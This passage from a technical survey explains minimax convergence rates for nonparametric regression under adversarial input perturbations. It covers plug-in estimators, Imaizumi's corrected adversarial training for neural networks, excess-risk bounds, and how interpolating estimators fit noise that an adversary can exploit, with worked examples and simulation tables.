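where x ranges over those inputs. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, whose first version dates from 2024, call f° the adversarial regression function. For a ball it is simply the mid-value of f*, and its loss is the largest half-spread of f* anywhere.

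The true regression function is therefore not always the best predictor. For example, let f*(x) = √x on the interval from 0 to 1, with r = 0.01. If we predict with f*, the adversary can move the input 0 to 0.01 and cause an error of 0.1, while the largest error of f° is 0.071. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1, even f° has a loss of ½ at any positive radius, because the adversary can move inputs across the jump.

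Since f* is unknown, the plug-in estimator first computes an ordinary estimate f̃ and then averages the local maximum and minimum of f̃. Replacing f* with f̃ changes each extreme by at most the sup-norm error of f̃, so the adversarial risk of the plug-in is at most

(clean sup-norm risk of f̃) + (largest half-spread of f*).

Conversely, every estimator's adversarial risk is at least its own clean sup-norm risk, and at least the loss of f°. So for any function class, the minimax adversarial rate is the clean sup-norm rate plus the largest half-spread of any function in the class. The proof assumes that the adversary has the same set of possible shifts at every input. The later L_q theorem does not need this assumption.

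Without averaging, splitting the error into estimation error and variation of f* bounds the adversarial risk of f̃ by its clean risk plus twice the largest half-spread. Averaging can therefore halve the adversarial term in this bound, but it does not change the rate.

Peng and Yang simulated the plug-in with two inputs and 200 observations, with f* as the distance from the centre of the unit square. The adversarial risk was 0.0273 for local linear regression and 0.0221 for the plug-in built on it, with standard errors of 0.001. A ridge penalty on the local slopes, which roughly imitates adversarial training, gave 0.0271. The penalty flattens each local fit but doesn't penalise differences between neighbouring fits, which the adversary can also exploit. The ranking is more informative than the values, because the radius used is unclear. The paper gives it as 0.5, but its simulations only go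 up to 0.1, and all three risks are too low for a sup-norm loss at any radius much above 0.02.

### Norms and directions

The smoothness condition is the same in every direction, so the minimax rate depends on the perturbation set only through its Euclidean size. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r lie at Euclidean distance r√d from its centre, so replacing an ℓ₂ ball of radius r with it multiplies the adversarial term by at most d^(q·min(1,β)/2), which is constant when d is fixed. For the squared error of a function with bounded slope, this upper bound is 2 with two inputs and 784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. The choice of norm could therefore have a large effect when d is large, and the theorem does not cover the case where d grows with n.

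Direction affects the rate itself when f* is smoother along some axes than others. Suppose that

|f*(x) − f*(z)| ≤ L₁|x₁ − z₁|^β₁ + … + L_d|x_d − z_d|^β_d,

with every βⱼ between 0 and 1, and let rⱼ be the extent of the perturbation set along axis j. The minimax sup-norm rate is then

(n/log n)^(−β̄/(2β̄+d)) + max_j rⱼ^βⱼ,

where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the βⱼ. For two inputs with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1/3, β̄ is 0.5, and with 10,000 observations the clean term is about 0.31. A perturbation of extent 0.05 along the first axis adds 0.05, which hardly matters. Along the second axis it adds 0.37, more than the whole clean term. If the smoothness were 0.5 in both directions, it would add 0.22 along either. An adversary who can move the input in every direction will use the least smooth one, so extra smoothness along the other axes improves the clean term and leaves the adversarial term as it was.

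### Classification needs a wider window

The same separation holds for classification, but the clean window is not always good enough. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study labels 0 and 1 and assume that the probability of label 1, as a function of the input, has smoothness β. The best ordinary classifier predicts 1 wherever this probability is at least ½. A small error in the estimated probability adds little risk by itself, but an attacker can change the prediction for any input within distance r of a boundary between the predicted labels.

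Suppose the probability rises above ½ over a short stretch of width h and then falls back. It exceeds ½ by about h^β there, so a classifier that gives the stretch the same label as its surroundings raises its ordinary risk by about h^(β+1). Giving the stretch a different label creates boundaries, and inputs of total length about r are then close enough to be moved across them. Ignoring the stretch is better when h is below r^(1/(β+1)), so Zhang and colleagues use a window at least that wide. With β = ½ and r = 0.01, this minimum width is 0.046, more than four times the radius.

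How much these stretches matter depends on how often the probability is close to ½. Suppose that it is within t of ½ with a chance of at most order t^α. When αβ < 1, the minimax excess over the lowest possible ordinary error rate is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

When αβ > 1, the second term is r. For some radii, no classifier can have both the best ordinary rate and the best adversarial rate, but this conflict does not arise in regression.

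### Which training methods attain the rate

Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training is minimax optimal. The closest later result concerns clean training. In a sufficiently wide neural network, training moves each weight so little that the network behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse such networks for Sobolev classes, which limit the mean square of the derivatives instead of their maximum. With smoothness s, the minimax adversarial risk is of order

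r^(2·min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

If s > d/2, a wide network trained on the ordinary squared loss, without perturbed inputs, attains this rate when training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Early stopping keeps the fitted function smooth, which controls the local sup-norm error. In experiments with f*(x) = sin(2πx) and noise of standard deviation 0.3, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued, at both r = 0.02 and r = 0.05.

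The basic inequality is too weak to prove that the worst-case minimiser itself is optimal. The penalty on f*, the product of the noise and the half-spread, is of order r^min(1,β), whereas the benchmark for squared error is of order r^(2 min(1,β)). A cancellation closes this gap for linear regression with few coefficients, but it is not known to occur for smoothness classes.

One variant of adversarial training avoids the product of noise and half-spread altogether. TRADES adds the largest change in the prediction to the clean loss, without comparing the shifted prediction with Y. For squared loss with equal weights, its objective is

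T(f) = E(Y − f(X))² + E max (f(x′) − f(X))².

Peng and Yang show that the adversarial risk of f against f*(X) is between (T(f) − σ²)/5 and 2(T(f) − σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. With unlimited data, the adversarial risk of the minimiser of T is therefore at most ten times the smallest possible. In the coin example from the first section, with r = 0.1 and a true slope of 1, the best slope is 0.990 under T and 0.891 under the worst-case loss. This comparison covers only unlimited data and gives no convergence rate for the estimator computed from a sample.

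At a fixed radius, ordinary adversarial training of neural networks can fail to converge to f*. That alone does not make it suboptimal, because the benchmark does not go to zero either. Adversarial training matches the benchmark only if its error shrinks in proportion to r^min(1,β) as the radius falls, and at the clean rate once the radius is below the critical value.

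## Neural-network regression trained on the worst-case squared loss

Imaizumi proves that, at a fixed radius, the worst-case minimiser over a class of large neural networks need not approach f* as the sample grows, even though such networks can approximate any continuous regression function. Imaizumi then changes the loss to make the minimiser converge. Another approach is to keep the usual loss and study how quickly the estimator approaches the function with the smallest adversarial risk.

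### A fixed radius can keep the estimate away from f*

Imaizumi's counterexample has two equally likely inputs, which differ only in their first coordinate, 0.3 or 0.7. The regression function is −1 when this coordinate is at most 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6 and stays there. The noise is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The adversary can move each coordinate by up to r = 0.5 within the unit cube, so the first coordinate can reach any value in [0, 0.8] from 0.3 and any value in [0.2, 1] from 0.7. Both perturbation sets therefore contain both inputs.

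This problem is easy for the clean estimator, which averages the outputs at each input. Its mean squared distance from f* is about 0.007/n.

The worst-case minimiser has to be constant wherever the two perturbation sets overlap. To see why, suppose that a function f varies on the overlap, with mid-value m and half-spread w there. Its worst-case loss at any observation is at least (|Y − m| + w)². The constant function m has the smaller loss (Y − m)² at every observation, so f can't be the minimiser. If the minimiser's value on the overlap is c, its mean squared distance from f* is

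½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = 1 + c²,

which is at least 1 for any sample size.

The argument applies to every sample and to any class that contains the constant functions. Imaizumi claims the result only with probability at least one half, because the printed proof unnecessarily considers only samples split almost evenly between the two inputs. The proof also changes the values of f* from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1 partway through, but the conclusion is correct.

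This example depends on a large radius. If r is below 0.2, the perturbation sets don't overlap, and a network can be constant on each and change between them. The worst-case minimiser then predicts the average output at each input, as the clean estimator does. For r between 0.2 and 0.4, the sets overlap but neither contains the other input, and the minimiser is not unique. With a large sample, every minimiser is close to 0 on the overlap, but its value at 0.3 can be anything from about −1.8 to 0 without changing the worst-case loss. So only some minimisers are right at both inputs.

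When the inputs fill an interval, a network can't avoid the bias by being flat around each input. Suppose f*(x) = x and the noise is independent. At any fixed radius, some flatter line has a lower adversarial risk than f*, for the same reason as in the one-slope example for linear regression. If the class contains that line and sample risks converge to true risks, the worst-case minimiser stays a positive distance from f*.

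### An output that moves with the input

The usual worst-case loss compares the prediction at a shifted input x′ with the output observed at the original input, although the correct value at x′ is f*(x′). Imaizumi's correction replaces Yᵢ with Ŷ(x′), a preliminary estimate of f* at the shifted input. The corrected estimator f̂ minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))²

over a class of networks, where the maximum is again over the perturbation set around Xᵢ. If Ŷ were exactly f*, then f* would have zero loss at every radius, and a flatter function would have no advantage.

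The preliminary estimate can use the same data as the network. For β up to 1, it can be the average output of the k nearest observations, with k of order n^(2β/(2β+d)). For any β, it can be the posterior mean from a Bayesian spline regression.

Let e = Ŷ − f* be the error of the smoothed output, ē its largest absolute value at any input, and Φ the smallest sup-norm distance between f* and a network in the class. Because f̂ minimises the corrected loss, its loss is at most that of the network closest to f*, which is at most (Φ + ē)². For f̂ itself, the expression inside the maximum is

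(f̂ − f*)² − 2e(f̂ − f*) + e².

The last term is never negative, so we can drop it. The maximum of what remains is at least the maximum of the first term minus the largest absolute value of the second. Hence

(1/n) Σᵢ max (f̂(x′) − f*(x′))² ≤ (Φ + ē)² + (2/n) Σᵢ max |e(x′)(f̂(x′) − f*(x′))|.

Up to constants, this is Imaizumi's new basic inequality. Φ is the approximation error and ē is the smoothing error. The last sum is the cross term, which replaces the noise term of the usual inequality and is at most 2ēD, where D is the sup-norm error of f̂. Unlike the general worst-case inequality, this one has no penalty of order r on the right, because both sides now compare functions at the same shifted input.

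### From local maxima to the sup-norm

The left side of the new inequality averages the largest squared error near each observation. Imaizumi's key lemma shows that such an average can be small only if the error is small everywhere. Let g be a non-negative continuous function on the unit cube, and let the inputs have a density of at least p₀ > 0 throughout the cube. Then

E max g(x′) ≥ c · r^d · sup g,

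where c depends only on p₀, d and the norm.

For the proof, let x* be a point where g is largest. Whenever the input X falls within r of x*, the perturbation set around X contains x*, so the local maximum equals sup g. The local maximum is never negative for other inputs, so its expected value is at least sup g times the probability that X falls within r of x*. That probability is at least p₀ times the volume of the part of the ball of radius r around x* inside the cube. This volume is smallest when x* is at a corner, where an ℓ∞ ball still covers a cube of side r, so c = p₀ for this norm.

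Applying the lemma to g = (f̂ − f*)² turns a bound on the average local error into a bound on D². Bounding the ordinary mean squared error does not bound D², as the estimate with narrow spikes in the previous section showed.

The factor r^d makes the lemma weak in high dimensions. With r = 1/8 and uniform inputs, the factor is 1/8 in one dimension, 1/64 in two and about one in 2.1 million in seven.

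### The rate and the size of the network

The lemma concerns new inputs, while the basic inequality concerns the sample. To connect them, Imaizumi shows that the expected local error at a new input is at most four times the sample average, plus a complexity term. This term is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely, divided by n. For networks of width W and depth L, it is of order (WL)² log(WL) log n / n.

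From here on, let D² and ē² stand for the expected values of those squares. Combining the three steps gives

c·r^d·D² ≤ 4(Φ + ē)² + 8ēD + (complexity term).

Here D appears on both sides. After dividing by c·r^d, the cross term is at most D²/2 plus a multiple of r^(−2d)·ē². Moving D²/2 to the left gives

D² ≤ C r^(−d) [ (WL)² log(WL) log n / n + Φ² + r^(−d)·ē² ].

This has the same form as Imaizumi's theorem. The smoothing error has the factor r^(−d) twice because solving for D squares the coefficient of the cross term.

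For a function of smoothness β, the approximation error Φ is of order (WL)^(−2β/d). A larger network reduces Φ² and raises the complexity term. Ignoring logarithms, the two are equal when

WL = n^(d/(4β+2d)),

and each is then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). If the squared smoothing error also falls at this rate and r stays fixed, then D² does too, up to logarithms. This is Stone's optimal rate for the squared sup-norm error. With β = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 observations, the product of width and depth is of order 10 and both terms are about 0.01.

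The proof uses this network size, but the printed corollary gives n^(2β/(2β+d)). In the same example, that size is 100, which makes the complexity term 1 and the bound useless. Imaizumi's paper has only one version, from July 2023, so the misprint remains uncorrected.

Imaizumi also proves convergence without a rate when f* is merely continuous. The smoothed output must again converge to f* in sup-norm.

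### What the network adds to the smoothed output

The theorem assumes that Ŷ already converges to f* at the optimal sup-norm rate. Ŷ therefore has the desired property before anyone trains a network, which raises the question of what the network contributes.

A shorter proof makes the dependence on Ŷ clearer. For any function g, let ⟨g⟩ be the square root of (1/n) Σᵢ max g(x′)². This quantity satisfies the triangle inequality, and f̂ is the network with the smallest ⟨Ŷ − f⟩. If f̄ is the network closest to f*, then

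⟨f̂ − f*⟩ ≤ ⟨f̂ − Ŷ⟩ + ⟨Ŷ − f*⟩ ≤ ⟨f̄ − Ŷ⟩ + ⟨Ŷ − f*⟩ ≤ Φ + 2ē,

where ē is again the largest error of Ŷ on the given sample. Now suppose that every ball of radius r centred in the cube contains at least a fraction q of the observed inputs. The argument of the key lemma also works for the sample average, and it gives

D ≤ (Φ + 2ē)/√q.

For a fixed radius, q is at least of order r^d once the sample is large enough. The squared bound therefore has one factor of r^(−d), whereas the smoothing error in the theorem has two.

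This bound has no complexity term, so making the network larger doesn't weaken it. Overfitting normally means that a function matches the noise in individual outputs, but the corrected loss replaces those outputs with Ŷ, whose value is known at every input. Once the perturbation sets cover the cube, a sufficiently large network will match a continuous Ŷ almost exactly.

In ordinary worst-case training, a smaller radius r means less bias, but in the corrected method r controls how much of the input space the loss covers, and the bound gets worse as r shrinks. With two uniform inputs and r = 1/8, q is about 1/64, so the guarantee for D is 8Φ + 16ē, at least 16 times the error of Ŷ. With the ℓ∞ norm and r = 1, every perturbation set is the whole cube, so the estimator is the network with the smallest sup-norm distance to Ŷ, and the guarantee improves to Φ + 2ē.

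A small class can still improve on Ŷ. Suppose that f* = 0, the class contains only constants and r = 1. If Ŷ ranges from −1 to 1.2, the corrected estimator is the midpoint, 0.1, so its error is 0.1, while the largest error of Ŷ is 1.2. The theorem's bound does not reflect such gains because it is never smaller than a multiple of the smoothing error.

The same question arises in Imaizumi's extensions. For functions whose smoothness varies across the domain, the theorem again requires Ŷ to converge at the target rate. For losses other than squared loss, the rate guaranteed for the network can be slower than the rate assumed for Ŷ. With absolute loss, the squared sup-norm error of the network is of order n^(−β/(β+d)), while the squared error of Ŷ must be of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For β = 1 and d = 2, these are n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2). The proof for these losses also requires Ŷ to be independent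 of the training sample, which is possible by splitting the data.

### Simulations

Imaizumi compared corrected adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training and clean least squares on three regression functions:

| Inputs | Regression function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 sin(4πx) − x + 0.5 |
| 2 | sin(4πx₁) + cos(2πx₂) |
| 7 | 2/(x₁ + 0.01) + 3 log(x₂⁷x₃ + 0.1)x₄ + 0.1x₅⁴x₆²x₇ |

The sample size ranged from 400 to 1,600, and the noise variance was 0.0001, 0.01 or 1. All three methods used a three-layer network with 40 units per layer, and both adversarial methods used r = 1/8. The smoothed output was the average of the three nearest observations. Imaizumi measured the sup-norm error as the largest error over 10,000 random inputs and repeated each run ten times.

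The error of the corrected estimator fell steadily with the sample size in nearly every setting. Ordinary adversarial training did about as well in some settings and worse in others. Imaizumi takes this variation as a sign that the bias of ordinary adversarial training depends on the shape of f*, which agrees with the calculations above. The error of clean least squares generally fell more slowly or did not fall.

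These results support the method more than they support the theorem. The theorem needs Ŷ to converge, so the number of neighbours has to grow with the sample. At n = 1,600 and β = 1, it prescribes on the order of 137 neighbours for one input variable and 40 for two. An average of three outputs with noise variance 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.58 at every input, however large the sample. If the network's error still falls despite that noise, the network is probably averaging some of it out. The second stage would then be improving the estimate, but the comparison omits the nearest-neighbour estimate itself, so it doesn't measure by how much.

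The example with seven inputs is also far from the conditions where the bound is useful. Each perturbation set fills at most (1/4)⁷ of the cube, so 1,600 of them cover less than a tenth of it, and the loss does not constrain the network elsewhere. The first term of the function also falls from 200 to 100 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.01, so errors in that thin layer can dominate the sup-norm.

### Convergence to the function with the smallest adversarial risk

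Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, keep the observed outputs in the loss. They compare the worst-case minimiser with the function that has the smallest adversarial risk at the given radius, rather than with f*. This function need not be a network, so their bounds include an approximation error. Earlier bounds for adversarial training covered only the gap between sample risk and true risk.

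Imaizumi's two-input example shows how much the choice of target matters, although it falls outside Liu and colleagues' conditions. At r = 0.5, the zero function has the smallest adversarial risk. The worst-case minimiser can be the constant equal to the average output, which has an excess adversarial risk of about 1/n. This estimator therefore converges quickly to the adversarial target, while its mean squared distance from f* stays above 1.

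The networks in this analysis have bounded slope. For each layer, one computes the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input in the ℓ∞ norm. The product of these factors, with any factor below 1 in the hidden layers raised to 1, must be at most K. The output then changes by at most K per unit of ℓ∞ distance. For β ≥ 1 and a loss that changes at a bounded rate with the prediction, the excess adversarial risk is at most of order

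K^(−β/(d+1)) + WL/√n + Kr/n + n^(−min(1/2, β/d)),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the approximation error, which falls as K grows because steeper networks can follow the target more closely. The second is the complexity of the network class. A larger K also requires a wider network, so it raises this term. The last comes from estimating the adversarial risk of the target function on a finite sample and is never the largest.

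Only the third term contains the radius. It comes from the grid argument of Mustafa and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues apply with a spacing of about r/n, so that the prediction changes by at most about Kr/n between neighbouring grid points.

Choosing K = n^((d+1)/(2d+3β)) balances the approximation error against the complexity and gives

n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r·n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)).

With β = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 observations, this is 0.27 + 0.005r, so the radius makes almost no difference. Liu and colleagues discuss how fast r could grow with n before the second term dominates. However, their assumptions keep every perturbation set inside the unit cube, so r can't exceed ½ and the second term never dominates.

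The bound on the same estimator's clean excess risk is n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r, so for a fixed radius r it levels off at r as n grows. The r term appears because the adversarial risk of even the best clean predictor can exceed its clean risk by a multiple of r.

The radius matters much more if the limit applies only to the adversary's average movement. Liu and colleagues consider an adversary who can change the data distribution as long as the average movement is at most r. This adversary can leave most observations alone and move a few a long way, to where the loss is high. The second term then becomes K·r, or about 52r in the same example.

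### A better rate for squared loss, but only at small radii

For squared loss, the clean excess risk is a squared distance, so the approximation error enters as a square. Liu and colleagues use this to improve the bound on the expected excess adversarial risk to

n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) + r·n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)),

again ignoring logarithms. The second term is again K·r, now with K = n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)), and it is the most that a shift of size r can change the output of a network with slope K. With β = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 observations, the bound is 0.13 + 22r. The two terms are equal at r = 0.006, and at r = 0.1 the second is about 2.2.

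Liu and colleagues prove the same bound for the squared L₂ distance to f*. This is compatible with Imaizumi's counterexample because the bound goes to zero only if the radius r shrinks quickly. To keep the faster rate, r must be at most of order n^(−(d+2β+1)/(2d+5β)), or n^(−5/9) in this example. At such small radii, the function with the smallest adversarial risk is close to f*.

The published theorem allows unbounded outputs if extreme values are exponentially rare. The 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues required outputs to lie between −1 and 1. When outputs and predictions are bounded, squared loss changes at a bounded rate, so the earlier bound also applies. That bound converges more slowly when the radius r is small, but it still goes to zero when r is fixed.

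For β = 1 and d = 2, the next table compares these rates with two clean rates that Liu and colleagues quote. The last column shows how many times more data it takes to reduce each bound by a factor of ten.

| Training and network class | General rate | Rate for β = 1, d = 2 | Extra data for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no limit on slope | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
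| Clean, bounded slope | n^(−β/(2β+d+1)) | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| Worst-case squared loss, bounded slope, very small r | n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) | n^(−2/9) | 32,000 times |
| Worst-case loss with a bounded rate of change, bounded slope | n^(−β/(2d+3β)) | n^(−1/7) | 10 million times |

The largest drop in the rate's exponent, from 1/2 to 1/5, occurs without an adversary. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the slope limit, which makes the class smaller and its approximation error larger. The bound for worst-case squared loss is faster than the clean bound for networks of bounded slope. It also covers the clean estimator, which is the case r = 0, so that clean bound can't be the best possible for squared loss. The table therefore does not measure how much an adversary slows convergence.

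That would require a lower bound, and Liu and colleagues have none beyond the clean minimax rate. They conjecture that the best adversarial rate is slower than the clean rate and depends on r. For adversarial risk against f*(X), Peng and Yang show that the minimax rate depends on r but equals the clean rate below the critical radius. Their result does not settle the conjecture for excess adversarial risk against Y, because that criterion compares the estimator with a different function.

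## Estimators that fit the training data exactly

Practitioners often train large neural networks until they reproduce every training output almost exactly, including the noise. An estimator interpolates the data if f̂(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ at every observation. Some interpolating estimators converge at the best possible rate when inputs are not perturbed. But if an adversary can move a new input onto a training input, the prediction will contain that observation's noise. With few input variables, this is likely even when the perturbation radius is tiny.

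### Interpolation at the clean minimax rate

Errors at isolated inputs do not affect the mean squared error, as an earlier example showed. We could therefore take any estimator with the optimal rate and replace its value at each Xᵢ with Yᵢ without changing its clean risk.

In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) analysed a less artificial example. Their estimator is a weighted average of the outputs that gives observation i weight K((x − Xᵢ)/h), where K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and zero otherwise. As x approaches Xᵢ, this weight grows without limit, so the prediction approaches Yᵢ. With h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) and a between 0 and d/2, the estimator attains Stone's rate for β up to 2. The upper limit on a keeps the mean squared weight finite, which controls the variance. In *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, Chhor,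 Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022) used local polynomials to extend the result to every β, and their estimator is also continuous with high probability.

The survey *Deep learning* describes such an estimator as a smooth estimate with small spikes added at the observations. The spikes can be very narrow. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit interval, h = 0.1 and a = 0.49, an observation has at least as much weight as all the others combined only within about 0.0000005 of its input, while neighbouring inputs are about 0.001 apart. A random new input rarely lands on a spike, but an adversary who can shift the input by up to 0.001 can usually reach one.

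### The largest noise within reach

Peng and Yang derive the best adversarial risk for any estimator that stays within δ of every training output, so that |f̂(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ| ≤ δ for all i. Exact interpolation is the case δ = 0. For normal noise and functions of smoothness β, the minimax risk against f*(X) is of order

r^(2·min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + E max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊².

The maximum is over the training inputs within r of a new input, and (t)₊ is t if t is positive and zero otherwise. Without the last term, this is the minimax rate given earlier for smooth regression functions.

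No estimator that fits every training output to within δ can avoid the last term. Suppose f* = 0, so that each output Yᵢ is pure noise ξᵢ. The estimator's absolute value at Xᵢ must then be at least |ξᵢ| − δ. The adversary can move the new input to any training input within r, and picks the one where this value is largest. Knowing f* would not remove this error, because the estimator would still have to fit the noisy outputs. The same reasoning applies to any smooth f*, since it varies little over a short distance.

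Peng and Yang attain the rate by starting from an estimator with a small local sup-norm error and moving its value at each Xᵢ just far enough to be within δ of Yᵢ. If each change is made as a narrow enough spike around Xᵢ, the estimator can be continuous or even differentiable and still attain the same rate.

### How close a fit costs how much

The largest of n normal noise terms is about σ√(2 log n). If δ is a large enough multiple of √(log n), the adversary therefore finds almost no excess noise, and the requirement to fit does not change the minimax rate. However, with n = 1,000, d = 1 and β = 1, the proof requires δ to be about 4.8σ, so the estimator hardly has to fit the training data.

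If δ grows more slowly than √(log n), the extra error from fitting the training data can dominate. For δ = σ(log n)^(1/4) and r at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk is at least of order exp(−½√(log n)). This bound falls only from 0.27 to 0.16 as n rises from 1,000 to a million, while the clean squared error for d = 1 and β = 1 falls by a factor of 100.

For a bounded δ, the added risk depends on n·r^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training inputs the adversary can reach. When n·r^d is small, it is roughly the chance that the adversary can reach at least one. If it can, the squared error is of order σ², so the last term is of order n·r^d. Once r is of order n^(−1/d), the adversary can reach a training input from a typical new input, and the risk no longer converges. For larger r, the adversary can choose among many noise terms. The largest of m squared normal terms is about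 2σ² log m, so once n·r^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(n·r^d). Always predicting zero then has a lower risk, since f* is bounded.

Peng and Yang's proof for bounded δ holds for δ up to about 0.67σ. The same orders hold for any fixed δ, because normal noise exceeds δ with positive probability, but the constants shrink as δ grows. At δ = σ, the mean of (|ξ| − δ)₊² is 0.15σ², compared with σ² for an exact fit.

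For d = 1, β = 1 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the clean squared error is 0.01. Without interpolation, the adversary adds r², which equals the clean error at r = 0.1. If the estimator interpolates, the adversary also adds 1,000r, which reaches 0.01 at r = 0.00001, so the tolerable radius is 10,000 times smaller.

Without interpolation, the tolerable radius is the critical radius given earlier, n^(−max(1,β)/(2β+d)). (The 2026 paper mistakenly has min(1,β) in this exponent, but the two are equal at β = 1.) With interpolation, the radius must also be at most n^(−(4β+d)/(d(2β+d))). The next table gives values for β = 1 and n = 1,000.

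| Inputs d | Clean squared error | Tolerable radius | Tolerable radius with interpolation | Radius at which convergence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With more input variables, the training inputs lie further apart, so the adversary needs a larger radius to reach one. If d is at least 5 and β is greater than d/(d − 4), interpolation does not lower the tolerable radius. Peng and Yang call this a blessing of dimensionality, although part of the rise in the tolerable radius again reflects a larger clean error.

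### Why more data can hurt

At a fixed radius r, a larger sample puts more training inputs within distance r of each new input. This helps an estimator that averages over noise, but an interpolating estimator fits the noise at each of these inputs, which gives the adversary more errors to exploit. The table shows the effect for f* = 0, a one-dimensional input distributed uniformly on the unit interval, noise variance 1 and r = 0.001. The adversarial risk of any exact interpolator is at least the expected value of the largest squared noise among the training points within distance r of a new input.

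| Sample size n | Mean number of training inputs within reach | Expected largest squared noise | Clean rate n^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 8.9 | 0.0005 |

Peng and Yang ran simulations that agree closely with this calculation. They drew 80 inputs uniformly from −2 to 2, with f*(x) = x³ − x and noise variance 0.5, and reported median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

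| Estimator | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, moved to within about 0.9 of each output | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, moved to within 0.3 of each output | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

On average, two training inputs lie within 0.05 of a new input, and the largest squared noise among them is 0.73 in expectation. This noise accounts for most of the singular-kernel estimator's error under attack. The minimum-norm network, which has the smallest weights among two-layer networks that fit the data exactly, was already inaccurate without an adversary. Its results also varied widely, with a standard error of 2.155 at r = 0.05, so they are weaker evidence.

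With f*(x) = x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 reduced the local polynomial's adversarial error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel estimator's from 1.233 to 2.246. In this design, the expected largest squared noise among the training points that the perturbation can reach rises by almost the same amount, from 1.17 to 2.20.

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, and scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 30 raised the median ordinary test error from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial error against the observed outputs, at r = 0.1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. It was lowest after 20 epochs, while the ordinary error was lowest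 after 30. With all seven predictors, the adversarial error rose less relative to the ordinary error, as the theory predicts. But longer training can also make a network steeper between observations, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fitting noise.

### Long coefficient vectors in linear regression

A linear function can't have a spike at each observation, but with enough coefficients it can still interpolate noisy data and predict well. Hao and Zhang (2024) study the minimum-norm interpolator under ℓ₂ perturbation in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They give conditions under which its clean excess risk goes to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit at any fixed perturbation radius.

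To see the mechanism in a simple design, let one input have variance 1 and true coefficient 1, and add 100,000 weak inputs with variance 0.0001 and true coefficient zero. The weak inputs have a total variance T of 10. They are nearly orthogonal across observations, so the interpolator can use them to fit each observation's noise separately. This requires coefficients with a squared length of about nσ²/T. The weak inputs barely affect predictions at a random new input, but the adversary can shift the input along the whole coefficient vector. The clean risk vanishes only if T/n goes to zero, since otherwise the weak inputs also absorb part of the signal. But as T/n goes to zero, the squared length grows without limit.

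With n = 1,000, noise variance 1 and r = 0.1, standard approximations give these values:

| Coefficients | Clean excess risk | Squared length | Adversarial risk against f*(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.011 | 102 | 1.2 |
| Ridge regression with penalty 0.1 | 0.011 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

Here a ridge penalty removes most of the damage without raising the clean risk. Hao and Zhang prove that this is not always possible. If the input variances and true coefficients fall off slowly enough, and some other conditions hold, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the clean risk converge more slowly than the interpolator's. They also show that, for two-layer networks wide enough to behave like neural tangent kernel regression, the clean risk can vanish while the adversarial risk diverges.

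Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of θ* onto the span of the observed inputs, so it is never longer than θ* and its adversarial risk cannot diverge. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that this risk can still be higher than a regularised estimator's. They use independent standard normal inputs and an adversary who can only shift the input perpendicular to θ*, so that the correct output stays the same. This adversary can exploit only the part of the estimate perpendicular to θ*, and ridge regression shrinks that part faster than it adds error along θ*.

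The effect is modest compared with that of noise. For a true vector of length 1, d = 4n and r = 0.4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 1.02 for the interpolator and 0.96 for ridge regression with the best penalty. Predicting zero everywhere gives 1.00, so neither estimator is much use at this sample size.

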